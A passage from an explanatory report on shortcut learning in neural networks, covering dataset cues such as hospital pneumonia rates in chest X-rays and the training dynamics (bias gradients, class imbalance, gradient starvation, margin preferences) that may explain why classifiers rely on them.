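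The drop on VQA-CP was much larger. MCB answered 41% of its yes-or-no questions correctly, which is worse than random guessing. This shows that MCB relied on the training frequencies, but not that it did not use the pictures. When a classifier is uncertain what a picture shows, it should favor the answers that were common in training, and VQA-CP penalizes this. MCB also beat the question-only model by 20 points on VQA-CP, compared with 17 on the ordinary second version, so the pictures still helped it a great deal.

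*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) later cast doubt on the remedies tested on VQA-CP, reporting that most of them exploited how the test was built. Answers that were common in training were rare in the test, so a method could improve its score by answering "yes" wherever the usual training answer was "no". The dataset also had no official validation set, and many researchers had tuned their methods on the test questions. The paper reports that answering at random beat the best published methods on some types of question. A method could therefore score well on VQA-CP by reversing the training frequencies while making little use of the image.

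### Pneumonia rates by hospital

The cues in these language and image datasets came largely from the people who wrote the text, but in medicine they can come from the places that supply the images. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the source of the pneumonia example that Geirhos and colleagues describe. The study had 42,396 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of them labelled as showing pneumonia, and 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 1.2% of them with that label. The researchers used another 3,807 from Indiana University, where the rate was 1.0%, as an outside test.

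The gap between the hospitals partly reflected how sick their patients were. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners used for patients too unstable to move. But Mount Sinai's labels also counted cases where a radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both Mount Sinai and NIH. The metal token in the corner helped, but removing it would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

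Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861 on pooled test images from Mount Sinai and NIH. A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the same pool, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. The pooled figure is higher because it includes many comparisons between a sick patient at Mount Sinai and a healthy one at NIH, and ranking by hospital alone usually orders these pairs correctly.

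Networks trained on a single hospital had AUCs of 0.802 within Mount Sinai and 0.750 within NIH, about the same as the joint network. The joint network therefore seems to have added the hospital's rate to the other evidence in the image instead of replacing that evidence. This is sensible as long as the hospitals keep the same mix of patients, but someone might expect the joint network's AUC of 0.931 to hold elsewhere, and at Indiana it was 0.815.

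Zech and colleagues then varied the pneumonia rates deliberately. Each training cohort had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall rate of 5%.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC, new images from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

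When the rates were equal, the network did about as well at Indiana as on new images from its own hospitals. As the rates diverged, its score on its own hospitals' images rose and its score at Indiana fell. In the first and last rows, predicting from the hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76. This experiment is the best evidence in the study that a difference in prevalence between groups causes the misleading scores, because the researchers changed little else. It is weaker evidence that the cue displaced what the network had learned about lungs. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the 95% confidence intervals for the network's highest and lowest scores there overlap.

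Using one hospital's data doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient images from emergency-department images every time, and the pneumonia rates were 41.1% and 32.8% respectively. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

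### Training data skewed on purpose

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, created training data in which the cue could not be separated from the disease. They used X-rays of 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure to train networks to recognise heart failure. They first confirmed that networks could detect other attributes in the images, with an AUC of 0.96 for sex, 0.91 for obesity and 0.97 for a pacemaker. They then selected training patients so that one attribute always matched the diagnosis, and tested the network on patients for whom the two were unrelated.

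With sex as the cue, AUC was 0.66, compared with 0.81 for a network trained on a similar number of patients without the skew. In two large public collections, skewing the data by sex lowered AUC for recognising pneumonia from 0.78 to 0.53, which is close to guessing, in one and from 0.82 to 0.63 in the other. Skewing by age, obesity and race also harmed performance. Skewing by pacemaker did not, although pacemakers are easy to see. However, so few patients had one that this estimate is very uncertain.

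Choosing different patients for each training set might itself have affected these results. To rule that out, the researchers kept the same patients and slightly blurred their images, using one strength of blur for heart failure and another for the rest. They tried three pairs of strengths, which a network could tell apart with an AUC of 0.98, 0.85 or 0.73. The skew clearly reduced performance for the two pairs that were easier to tell apart, but not for the hardest.

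This last result counts against blaming the data alone. All three blurs matched the diagnosis perfectly in training, so the data permitted each shortcut equally. The networks relied on the blur when it was easy to detect, so the outcome also depended on what they could learn easily.

Jabbour and colleagues found a partial remedy that worked without changing the skewed data. They trained a network to recognise pneumonia in patients without the skew, froze everything except its final layer, and trained that layer on the skewed heart-failure data. With age as the cue, AUC rose from 0.66 to 0.84. The method needs a second diagnosis that has similar visible signs and whose labels are not strongly skewed in the same way. Most of the benefit disappeared when the pneumonia labels also closely matched an easily detected blur.

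### Removing the known cues

If the data cause the problem, removing the cues should solve it, and sometimes it largely does. Equal pneumonia rates closed the gap between Indiana and the other two hospitals, and training on single-failure claims taught the welfare networks most of the conditions they had missed. Making a network insensitive to one cue can also help. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a classifier trained so that its output did not depend on whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back. It did better at outside hospitals than one trained in the usual way.

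These successes required someone to know the cue. Where many small cues overlap, as in SNLI, removing some of them can create others, as Gururangan and colleagues saw when they considered deleting the easy examples. If engineers removed every contradiction that contains "no", the word would remain mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, and so would become evidence against contradiction. Feng and colleagues describe a similar failure with SWAG, a dataset whose creators chose wrong answers that simple models, some of which saw only part of the input, had trouble telling from right ones. BERT, using the full input, solved it easily, and Feng and colleagues warn that such a dataset may still contain cues that stronger models can use.

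Replacing crowd workers with language models doesn't remove the cues either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could again predict the label from the hypothesis alone when any of three language models wrote the hypotheses. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also did much better on the other models' sentences than on SNLI, so the models' writing probably shares some patterns. Some dataset builders now search for cues systematically. *MedQA-MM* (2026) uses language models to check medical image questions for visible text, treatment devices and revealing wording in the answer options.

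Another approach keeps the data and gives more influence to the examples that contradict a cue. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* compared ten such methods on three datasets of sentence pairs. With ordinary training, BERT's accuracy averaged 87.8% on the usual tests and 50.7% on tests where the familiar cues fail. Group DRO raised accuracy on the harder tests to 63.2%, and the paper's own method, which blends features from examples that contradict the cue into those that follow it, raised it to 67.1%. Accuracy on the usual tests stayed at about 87% with both methods, so the paper's method reduced the gap from 37 points to 20.

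The usual test contains the same cues as the training data, so a model can still rely on them without getting a low score that would alert engineers. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a hypothesis-only model to reduce the influence of training examples that the hypothesis gives away. That model still associated "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" with contradiction. Leaving out the correction lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.20 percentage points, but we can't tell from that figure how much the final model still relied on those words.

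The data account is most convincing when the cue matches every training label, as in the experiments of Jabbour and colleagues. Most real cues are less reliable, and networks sometimes rely on them more than on a feature that predicts every label. The Waterbirds images, for instance, contained evidence against relying on the background, and group DRO used that evidence much better than ordinary training did.

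## Why networks learn the label frequencies first

The Waterbirds network relied almost entirely on the background after one pass through its training data, and made real use of the birds only later. Researchers who blame training dynamics start from observations like this. They think that the order in which a network learns things matters most, and that it learns the label frequencies first.

### The push on the output bias

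Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every adjustable number a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each number. For the output bias b, a few lines of algebra give it exactly. With two labels, the network computes a score z from the input, adds b, and converts the sum into a probability q = 1/(1 + e^−(z + b)). If y is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one, the cross-entropy is −y ln q − (1 − y) ln(1 − q). The slope of q with respect to b is q(1 − q), so the slope of the loss is

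−y(1 − q) + (1 − y)q = q − y.

Averaging over the training data gives

gradient on b = average predicted probability − label frequency.

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it lowers b while the average prediction is too high. With more than two labels, the same formula holds for each label's bias.

In the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays, 50 of them positive, a network whose predictions all start at 50% has a gradient on the bias of 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. The gradient stays positive until the average prediction has fallen to 5%, so every step until then lowers the bias. Networks usually train on small random batches instead of the full data, but this makes little difference. With batches of 20, the first step would raise the bias only if the batch contained at least 11 positive cases, and the chance of that is below one in a billion.

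The gradient on the weight of an input feature x is the average of (q − y)x, and the contributions of different cases can cancel. Suppose x is +1 if the X-ray shows a certain shadow and −1 if it doesn't. The shadow appears in all 50 sick patients and in half of the healthy ones. At the start, the 475 healthy patients with the shadow push the weight down, and the 475 without it push the weight up by the same amount. Only the sick patients' contributions remain, so the gradient is −0.025. This is one eighteenth the size of the gradient on the bias, even though the shadow is useful evidence.

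The cancellation depends on how the feature is coded. If x is 0 instead of −1 when there is no shadow, half of the healthy patients contribute nothing to the gradient and the other half all contribute with the same sign. The gradient is then +0.21, so the first step makes the shadow count as evidence against pneumonia. Any feature that has the same sign in most cases acts partly as a second bias.

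For a cue coded as 1 or 0, the gradient on its weight is the share of cases with the cue, multiplied by the difference between the average prediction for those cases and their prevalence. Gradient descent therefore pushes predictions towards each group's prevalence, just as it pushes them towards the overall label frequency, but the push is weaker for small groups. In the two-hospital example, the initial gradient is 0.465 for hospital B's 940 images and −0.015 for hospital A's 60.

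### Accuracy on the rare label

As the bias falls, predictions for the rare label get worse. When every prediction moves from 50% to 5%, the average loss on negative cases falls from 0.693 to 0.051, while the average loss on positive cases rises from 0.693 to 3.00. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, worked out when this happens. They split the gradient into a part R from the rare label and a part C from the common one. If α is the angle between the two parts, a small step lowers the loss on the rare label only when

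|R| + |C| cos α > 0.

Early in training, the ratio of |C| to |R| is roughly the ratio of the class sizes. With 19 common cases for every rare one, α must be below about 93 degrees for a training step to reduce the loss on the rare cases. With equal classes of similar difficulty, any angle below 180 degrees is enough. On the output bias alone, the two parts point in exactly opposite directions, so when the classes are unequal, the bias shifts toward the common label.

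In one experiment with an imbalance of 60 to 1, accuracy on the common label quickly rose to 100% while accuracy on the rare label dropped to zero. Scaling R and C, the gradients from the rare and common cases, to the same length before adding them removed the drop when each step used all the training data. Scaling did not remove it with small batches, because a gradient computed from a few rare cases has a noisy direction.

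In *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) looked for the same drop in 30 public datasets with two labels. For comparison, they first trained networks to distinguish pairs of iris species with equal numbers of each, and training accuracy on both species reached 100% within 20 passes. On the imbalanced datasets, accuracy on the common label reached at least 99% within three passes. On most of these datasets, training accuracy on the rare label fell to 0% before recovering.

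The exceptions show that imbalance alone does not cause the drop. One dataset with 110 common cases for every rare one showed no drop because its two classes were very easy to separate. Another, at 111 to 1, had more than 1,290 rare cases. Its network learned the rare label more slowly than the common one, but without the drop. The drop was also minimal in the datasets with the mildest imbalance.

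By the end of training, the networks fit both labels almost perfectly, but they still did worse on rare cases in the test data. Mustapha and colleagues argue that learning the rare label late leaves a network with features that don't carry over to new cases. The shortage of rare cases is at least as likely an explanation. One dataset had 281 cases, only 7 of them rare, and a network can't learn much about a label from so few examples, whichever label it learns first. The researchers retrained the networks with duplicated rare cases, which should remove the early push towards the common label. Accuracy on rare test cases improved but remained poor on the most imbalanced datasets.

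### The constant component in linear networks

The gradient on the bias gives the direction of only a single step. To show that the label frequencies come first over a whole run of training, Rubruck and colleagues used linear networks, whose layers only multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results. A network with several such layers learns in stages, as more realistic networks do, even though it can't represent anything that a single layer couldn't. Under certain conditions, an exact formula describes the whole course of its training.

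The task has eight items, each with three labels arranged in a hierarchy. The network receives each item as a separate on/off input. Suppose each half of the items shares one label, each quarter shares another, and each item also has one of its own. The constant prediction that minimizes squared error is then 0.5 for a label shared by half the items, 0.25 for one shared by a quarter, and 0.125 for an item's own label.

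Learning in such a network splits into independent components. Each component pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs, and its singular value s measures how strongly the two go together in the training data. If the weights start small, the component's strength follows an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = (s/d) / [1 − (1 − s/(d·a₀)) e^(−2st/τ)]

Here a₀ is the starting strength, d is the size of the input pattern in the data, and τ sets the time scale. Components with larger singular values grow faster because s multiplies t in the exponent.

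A bias in the first layer is equivalent to an extra input that always equals 1. It strengthens the constant component, which treats all items alike and links the average input to the average output. Another component contrasts the first four items with the last four. The two patterns are equally strong in the labels, and both have a squared size of 1 in the inputs before the extra input is added. The extra input adds 8 to the squared size of the constant pattern, one for each item, and nothing to that of the contrast, where four items count positively and four negatively. The singular value of the constant component is therefore √9 = 3 times that of the contrast, and the constant component grows about three times as fast.

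Rubruck and colleagues prove a more general version. They measure the similarity between each pair of examples, first by inputs and then by labels. If all these similarities are positive, and the constant pattern is a natural component of both sets of similarities, then the constant component has the largest singular value. It weights every example equally, so the positive similarities add up. Any other component must give some examples positive weights and others negative ones, so part of the sum cancels.

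The bias can start at zero, as long as training can change it. An output bias acts even sooner than one in the first layer because it changes the output directly, while a first-layer bias affects the output only through the second layer's weights, which start small.

The researchers observed three signs of this phase in networks with bias terms. First, the outputs changed during training but stayed nearly the same for every input. Second, at each level of the hierarchy, the networks' success at leaving out wrong labels approached that of the optimal constant solution. Third, the average output moved very close to the optimal constant solution before moving away again. Linear networks without bias terms learned the task but skipped this phase.

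### Images and people

The proof covers only linear networks, so Rubruck and colleagues looked for the same signs in convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. They replaced the eight items with eight kinds of handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection, and all three signs appeared. They found the same pattern with photographs of animals and vehicles. The outputs also moved towards the optimal constant solution when networks learned to tell two digits apart, one twice as common as the other, and when they learned to recognise 40 attributes of celebrities' faces. In both tasks, this happened with squared error and with cross-entropy.

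Convolutional networks without bias terms still showed the effect. The researchers suspected that the images were responsible, since all MNIST digits share features such as ink near the centre and a blank border. These shared features work like an input that always equals 1. To test this, the researchers made larger images in which each kind of digit had a separate area. Networks without bias terms then showed no early movement towards the optimal constant solution.

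This is good evidence that shared image content can replace a bias term, but the altered images also make the task easier, because a network can identify a digit from its position alone. An easier task might shorten the early phase. The similarities between images still support the researchers' explanation. In the ordinary digits, one component was far stronger than the rest and nearly constant across images, and it was absent in the altered digits. The ordinary photographs and faces also had such a component, so most image collections probably do.

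People also learned the hierarchical task. In daily sessions of about an hour over three days, ten participants saw pictures of eight planets and had to choose the three plants that belonged to each. They received full feedback after every answer and repeated each trial until they got it right. Early on, they chose the plants that belonged to many planets more often than was correct, as they would if they were following the optimal constant solution. A second group of 46 people, recruited online, learned more slowly but showed the same pattern.

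The pattern in people doesn't show that they learn by gradient descent. Participants earned a bonus point for every plant they got right on the first attempt, so guessing the common plants was sensible. Rubruck and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the pattern comes from how the brain works or from similarities among the pictures.

### Word frequencies in language models

A language model is a classifier whose labels are the possible next words. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that these models first predict each word according to how often it occurs, regardless of context. They then rely on the previous word, and only later make more nuanced predictions. Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, found that translation models were also at this first stage after a few hundred training steps.

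Meister and colleagues tried to skip this stage by setting each word's output bias to the logarithm of its frequency before training. On five of six datasets, these models translated better early in training than models with the usual starting values, and on five of six their final quality was as good or better. Setting the biases this way can therefore avoid some of the time spent learning word frequencies.

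They also found that the output biases hardly moved from their starting values during training, even when those values were all zero. The models must have stored the word frequencies in other weights. This fits the finding that convolutional networks don't need bias terms. A large model computes hundreds of features, and if many of them have a similar value in every context, small changes to their weights can have the same effect as a bias. So an engineer who inspects only the output biases may not find the label frequencies.

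### Favouring one label before training

The calculations so far assumed that an untrained network gives every label about the same probability, but many networks don't. In *Initial Guessing Bias*, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2024) passed photographs of cats and dogs through small convolutional networks with random weights. One design usually put about half of the images in each class. Another usually put nearly all of them in one class, and the random weights determined which class.

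The designs differed in two standard operations. The lopsided one used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region. The even one used tanh, which treats positive and negative numbers symmetrically, and average pooling. After ReLU, no feature is negative, so each has a positive average across images. The next layer multiplies these averages by random weights, which gives each label's score a random offset that is the same for every image. *Initial Guessing Bias* shows that adding layers amplifies an existing imbalance but does not create one, and that the way engineers rescale the input data can also cause or strengthen an imbalance. A follow-up, *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025), describes the effect as strong when these random offsets outweigh the differences between inputs.

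This initial preference doesn't depend on the label frequencies, since the network has not yet seen any labels. But it limits accuracy until training removes it. If two classes are equally common and a network assigns a share G of the inputs to one of them, its accuracy can't exceed 1.5 − G, which is 60% when G is 90%. In the researchers' experiments, training took longer to remove a stronger preference.

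Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, followed this process batch by batch in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common kinds of image. Before training, the network gave one label an average probability close to 1 and the others almost nothing. The bias formula then gives a gradient of about 0.9 for the favoured label and −0.1 for each of the others. During the first pass through the data, the average probabilities of all ten labels converged to about 0.1, their frequency in the data. Accuracy changed later than the probabilities did. Under cross-entropy, both then rose together for all ten labels.

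The network thus moved from a random constant to approximately the optimal one, and only then began to distinguish between the images. The choice of loss mattered for this last step. The researchers also trained with a loss designed to tolerate mislabelled data, which ignores any example whose given label has a probability of 10% or less. The probabilities still converged at first, but the loss then ignored most examples of the nine other labels, so the favoured label's probability rose again. Accuracy stayed perfect on that label and poor on the others. Cross-entropy avoids this because it responds most strongly to the examples that the network gets most wrong.

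### The bias later in training

Label frequencies determine where the bias moves at first, but not necessarily where it ends up. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) studies a linear classifier with a single bias on data that a straight boundary can separate perfectly. The paper uses the exponential loss, which resembles cross-entropy for cases that the classifier gets right by a wide margin.

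At each step, the bias moves towards ½ ln(A⁺/A⁻), where A⁺ and A⁻ are sums over the positive and negative cases. The more confidently the weights classify a case correctly, the less it adds to its sum. If the weights start at zero, every case counts as 1 at first, so A⁺ and A⁻ equal the class sizes. With 50 positive and 950 negative cases, the bias first moves towards ½ ln(50/950) = −1.47, which is the best constant answer under this loss.

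As the weights grow, cases far from the boundary soon add almost nothing to the sums, which then depend on the support vectors, the training cases closest to the boundary. If the two labels have similar support vectors, the bias returns towards zero no matter how many more cases one label has. In simulations where one label had more cases and the other had more support vectors, the bias first favoured the label with more cases and then the other.

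The researchers checked this in a deep network trained to distinguish the digits 4 and 9. The training data had slightly more 9s (5,862 against 5,743), but 4 had more support vectors (195 against 178). The output bias settled at about 0.16 in favour of 4. Class sizes alone would predict a bias of 0.01 in favour of 9. A simple count of support vectors correctly predicts a bias in favour of 4, but of only about 0.05. The experiment therefore supports the theory's prediction of the bias's sign more than its prediction of the size.

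A bias that has settled at the wrong value can keep causing errors for a long time. Accuracy depends on the bias's size relative to the weights, and the weights grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In simulations, accuracy sometimes took a million passes to recover on test cases close to the boundary, but it was nearly perfect on ordinary test cases after about a hundred. The analysis does not cover cases where no boundary separates the labels perfectly, as in most medical data.

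### Unfamiliar inputs

A network that has learned to use its inputs can still return to the constant answer when the inputs are unlike its training data. Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on shifted versions, such as sketches instead of photographs or reviews by different customers. The more easily a separate classifier could tell the test data from the training data, the closer the networks' predictions were to the optimal constant solution.

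They traced this to the size of the features inside the network. Trained weights respond strongly to combinations of features that are common in familiar inputs but mostly missing from unfamiliar ones. The signal from an unfamiliar input therefore shrinks from layer to layer, until the bias terms largely determine the output. When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, the bias terms alone produced an output close to the optimal constant solution.

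A simpler explanation for classifiers trained on equally common labels is that their scores shrink, which always makes the probabilities more even. Even probabilities are also the optimal constant solution for such data. Another experiment by the same researchers helps to rule this out. They trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer, which was 1 for the correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common labels, the best constant prediction is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 for every label. As the researchers added noise to the images, the predictions approached −3.5, whereas shrinking outputs would have approached zero. The networks also declined to answer more often, which was the right choice for images they could no longer recognise.

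Imbalanced data provide a more direct test. In *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common label had 100 times as many examples as the rarest. When the researchers gave the networks an image of a single solid colour, the predicted probabilities closely matched the label frequencies. The match disappeared when the researchers removed the networks' bias terms. Unlike the translation models, these networks had stored the label frequencies in their bias terms as a default answer.

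Predictions tend to return to the constant, but there are known exceptions. Kang and colleagues found that images deliberately altered to fool a digit classifier moved its predictions further from the constant. Speckled noise on photographs of faces had the same effect on a network that estimated age. It raised the estimates, possibly because the network processed uneven texture as it would wrinkles. Kang and colleagues' theory implies that the final bias matches the label frequencies only if the training cases nearest the boundary have the same mix of labels as the rest, which agrees with the analysis by Vedantam and colleagues.

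### A phase that passes

The early phase can explain why a finished model ignores its input, but only if something makes the phase last. In most of these experiments, it ended. The linear networks went on to learn the hierarchy perfectly, the ResNet-50 recovered under cross-entropy, and the networks that had dropped to 0% accuracy on a rare label later classified nearly all of its training cases correctly. Even the networks of Kang and colleagues gave their default answer mostly on inputs they had not learned to handle.

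The bias formula gives no reason to expect learning to stop at the best constant answer either. When the bias in the X-ray example reaches −2.94, every prediction is 5% and the gradient on the bias is zero. But the gradient on the weight of the shadow, coded as +1 or −1, is −0.0475, nearly twice what it was at the start. Reaching the constant answer therefore increases the gradient towards using the evidence, at least in a model this simple.

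The welfare-benefit networks are also hard to explain this way, because their two labels were equally frequent, so there was no most common answer to predict. The group version of the formula explains them better. Few claimants failed on distance alone, so their examples gave the network only a weak push towards using distance, which explains why it would learn that condition last. But a weak push adds up over many steps, so the dynamics account still needs to explain what cancels it, or why training ends before it takes effect.

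## Why the solution can last to the end of training

In the simple X-ray model, nothing kept training at the best constant answer. In a deeper network, the first steps towards using a neglected input may raise the loss, which could keep training at that answer.

### Mazes and the starting point

In *Critical Percolation as a Framework to Analyze the Training of Deep Networks*, Ringel and de Bem (2018) trained networks to decide whether a maze can be solved. Each maze is a square grid in which a random 59% of the cells are black. A second image marks the starting point, a two-by-two square at a random position. The maze is solvable if a path of black cells connects this square to the centre using only horizontal and vertical moves.

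Ringel and de Bem's network can solve this task exactly. Each layer receives the maze and an image of the cells reached so far. With suitable weights, it marks every black cell next to one already marked, so the marks spread outwards from the starting point. The last step checks whether the marks have reached the centre. Ringel and de Bem wrote down weights that carry out this procedure, known as a breadth-first search, and proved that they work if the network has enough layers.

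Training usually found a much worse rule. On 16-by-16 mazes, the normalised error, which has a baseline of 50%, never fell below 44% in 14 attempts of 500 passes each. The weights showed that the small improvement came from using the number of white cells near the centre, since mazes with many of them are less often solvable. The networks ignored the starting point completely. The outcome depended on the initial weights. Three of seven runs that started with only positive weights learned a slightly flawed breadth-first search, with an error of about 9%. On 32-by-32 mazes, every network ended up ignoring part of the input, including those with positive initial weights.

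The researchers then removed the cue by giving each maze five starting points with a path to the centre and five without, so knowing the maze alone did not help predict the label. The error was now 50% at both sizes, and the outputs hardly depended on either image. Ringel and de Bem call this a "total neglect minimum", which in this report's terms means that training had reached the optimal constant solution and stayed there.

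They explain this with a calculation. Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of ½ + α + β in half of the cases and ½ + α − β in the other half. The useful signal α requires the starting point. The noise β comes from the shape of the maze, which is unrelated to the label in this dataset. For small values, the average cross-entropy is approximately

0.693 − 2α + 2β².

The loss therefore falls below that of the constant answer only if the signal α is greater than β². If β is 0.1, the loss rises to 0.711 when α is 0.001 and falls to 0.673 when α is 0.02.

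Ringel and de Bem argue that noise in the outputs grows before any useful signal does. Every layer has direct access to the maze, but information about the starting point has to pass through all the layers before it can affect the answer. As the weights grow, the outputs would begin to vary with the maze long before they varied usefully with the starting point. The loss would rise before it fell, so gradient descent would return to the constant answer. They call this barrier a "wall of noise".

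The formula for the loss follows from the definitions, but the claim that α stays below β² near the constant solution is a conjecture. The researchers checked it on 100 random paths between the constant solution and the search solution, and the signal was always far too weak near the constant solution. This result is good support for the conjecture, but a network has so many weights that 100 paths can't rule out an easier one.

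The networks' biases may also be a simpler obstacle. The networks that gave a constant answer had a bias of about −10 in their layers, which use the sigmoid function to keep their outputs between 0 and 1. The sigmoid is almost flat at −10, with a slope of about 0.00005, so hardly any information about the starting point could pass through 16 such layers. The gradient towards using the starting point would therefore be close to zero even without noise.

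The calculation fits the runs with 50% error better than those with 44%, where the shape of the maze was partly informative. Ringel and de Bem describe the maze as a toy problem and leave tests on other tasks to future work. Their mechanism needs a deep network and an input that is useless until it has crossed many layers. The welfare-benefit networks had at most three hidden layers, so this mechanism probably doesn't explain why they ignored the distance to the hospital.

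### Gradient starvation

Even without a barrier, a cue can weaken the gradients that would teach the classifier to use other evidence. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect, in which frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones.

Suppose a logistic model with one weight predicts two equally common labels, coded +1 and −1, from a cue that has the same codes and matches the label in 95% of cases. The model multiplies the cue by its weight and converts the result into a probability. Each case pushes on the weight in proportion to the probability the model gives the wrong label, which is 50% at the start. The weight settles when the model gives 95% to the label the cue indicates, where the log-odds are ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94.

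Now add a second feature that matches the label every time, but which the model has not yet begun to use.

| | Before training | After the cue's weight settles |
|---|---|---|
| Push from each case the cue gets right | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Push from each exception | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Average push towards the second feature | 0.50 | 0.095 |

The gradient from cases that the cue predicts correctly is now a tenth of its initial size, so a feature that helps only with those cases would lose 90% of its gradient. The average gradient for the second feature has fallen by about four fifths, and half of what remains comes from the 5% of cases that are exceptions to the cue.

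In this model, starvation only delays learning the second feature. That feature's weight keeps growing, the cue's weight drifts down towards about 1.47, and the model eventually gets every case right. The delay is much longer if the cue has no exceptions. Once the cue gives every correct label a probability of 99.9%, the push towards any other feature is at most 1/500 of its initial size. Starvation lasts to the end of training only if training ends during the delay or something limits the weights.

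Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proved that the effect can persist when training includes weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. They define one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the network's response to the second at the end of training. Their theorem applies to cross-entropy training with two labels and two features that differ in strength and are weakly linked in the training examples. It also assumes a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights.

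The researchers also showed the effect in a network with 500 hidden units that classified points in a plane. When the two classes overlapped slightly in the horizontal direction, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the classes just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to some of the points. Longer training, weight decay and a different training algorithm made no difference.

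Their tests on images are harder to interpret. In one, the colour of a handwritten digit matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. A network trained on these images had a test accuracy of 23.7%, compared with 73.0% for one trained on grey images. But a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape matched the label only 75% of the time, and colour was the better evidence in training. A classifier that made ideal use of both would follow the colour whenever they disagreed and would score 10% on the test, so starvation isn't needed to explain this result.

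The test on celebrity faces is more convincing, because the hair determines the label. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images, and ordinary training reached 40.4% accuracy on them. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which should counter starvation according to the theory, raised accuracy on them to 83.2%, though the researchers had to tune four settings to achieve this. They also say starvation can be useful, since a network that ignores weaker features is less likely to overfit when the strong feature remains reliable.

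Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, looked for the shrinking gradient in a classifier that detects toxic comments, where the cue was a mention of a demographic group. The gradient from comments that fitted the cue quickly fell to almost nothing, while the gradient from the exceptions began high and faded later. They also trained a generative classifier, which learns to predict the text from the label and then picks the label that makes the text most probable. Its gradient did not shrink, because its predictions of the text could always improve.

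With the same architecture, the generative classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 61.4%, against 35.7% for the ordinary one, but its average accuracy was lower, at 79.8% against 91.4%. Generative classifiers also had the best accuracy in the worst group or on data from new sources in all five benchmarks that Li, Kumar and Pathak tested, which included satellite images and microscope slides. So the shrinking gradient occurs well outside toy models. Whether it causes the reliance on cues is less certain, because gradients shrink in any classifier that fits its training data, and the two approaches differ in other ways too.

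### The preference for large margins

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) described a task in which a cue dominates even though another feature predicts every label perfectly. The task violates an assumption behind the proof of gradient starvation, so they instead explained the cue's dominance by the solution that training approaches if it goes on for long enough.

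With labels coded as +1 and −1, the margin of a case is its label times the classifier's score, so it is positive when the answer is right. Once a linear classifier gets every training case right, scaling up its weights always reduces the cross-entropy further, but never to zero. As the weights grow during training, their proportions approach those of the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest sum of squared weights of any linear classifier that gives every training case a margin of at least 1.

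A small calculation shows how this can favour a cue. Suppose a feature of size 1 always matches the label, and a cue of size 10 matches it in all but 10 training cases. This is roughly like a small bird in front of a large background. Each case also has 1,000 noise features, which are random numbers of typical size 1, unrelated to the label.

A classifier that uses only the perfect feature needs a weight of 1, so its sum of squares is 1. A classifier that uses the cue needs a weight of only 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the sum and gives the ordinary cases a margin of 1. The 10 exceptions then have a margin of −1, so each needs another 2 to reach the same margin. Because every case has its own pattern of noise, small weights on the 1,000 noise features can add 2 to one exception's margin while barely affecting the other cases. The squares of these weights add up to about 4/1,000 for each exception,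 or 0.04 for all 10.

The total for the cue is 0.05, a twentieth of that for the perfect feature. Long training therefore leads to a classifier that relies mainly on the cue and memorises the exceptions by their noise. It gets every training case right, but it gets new exceptions wrong because their noise is different and it follows the cue.

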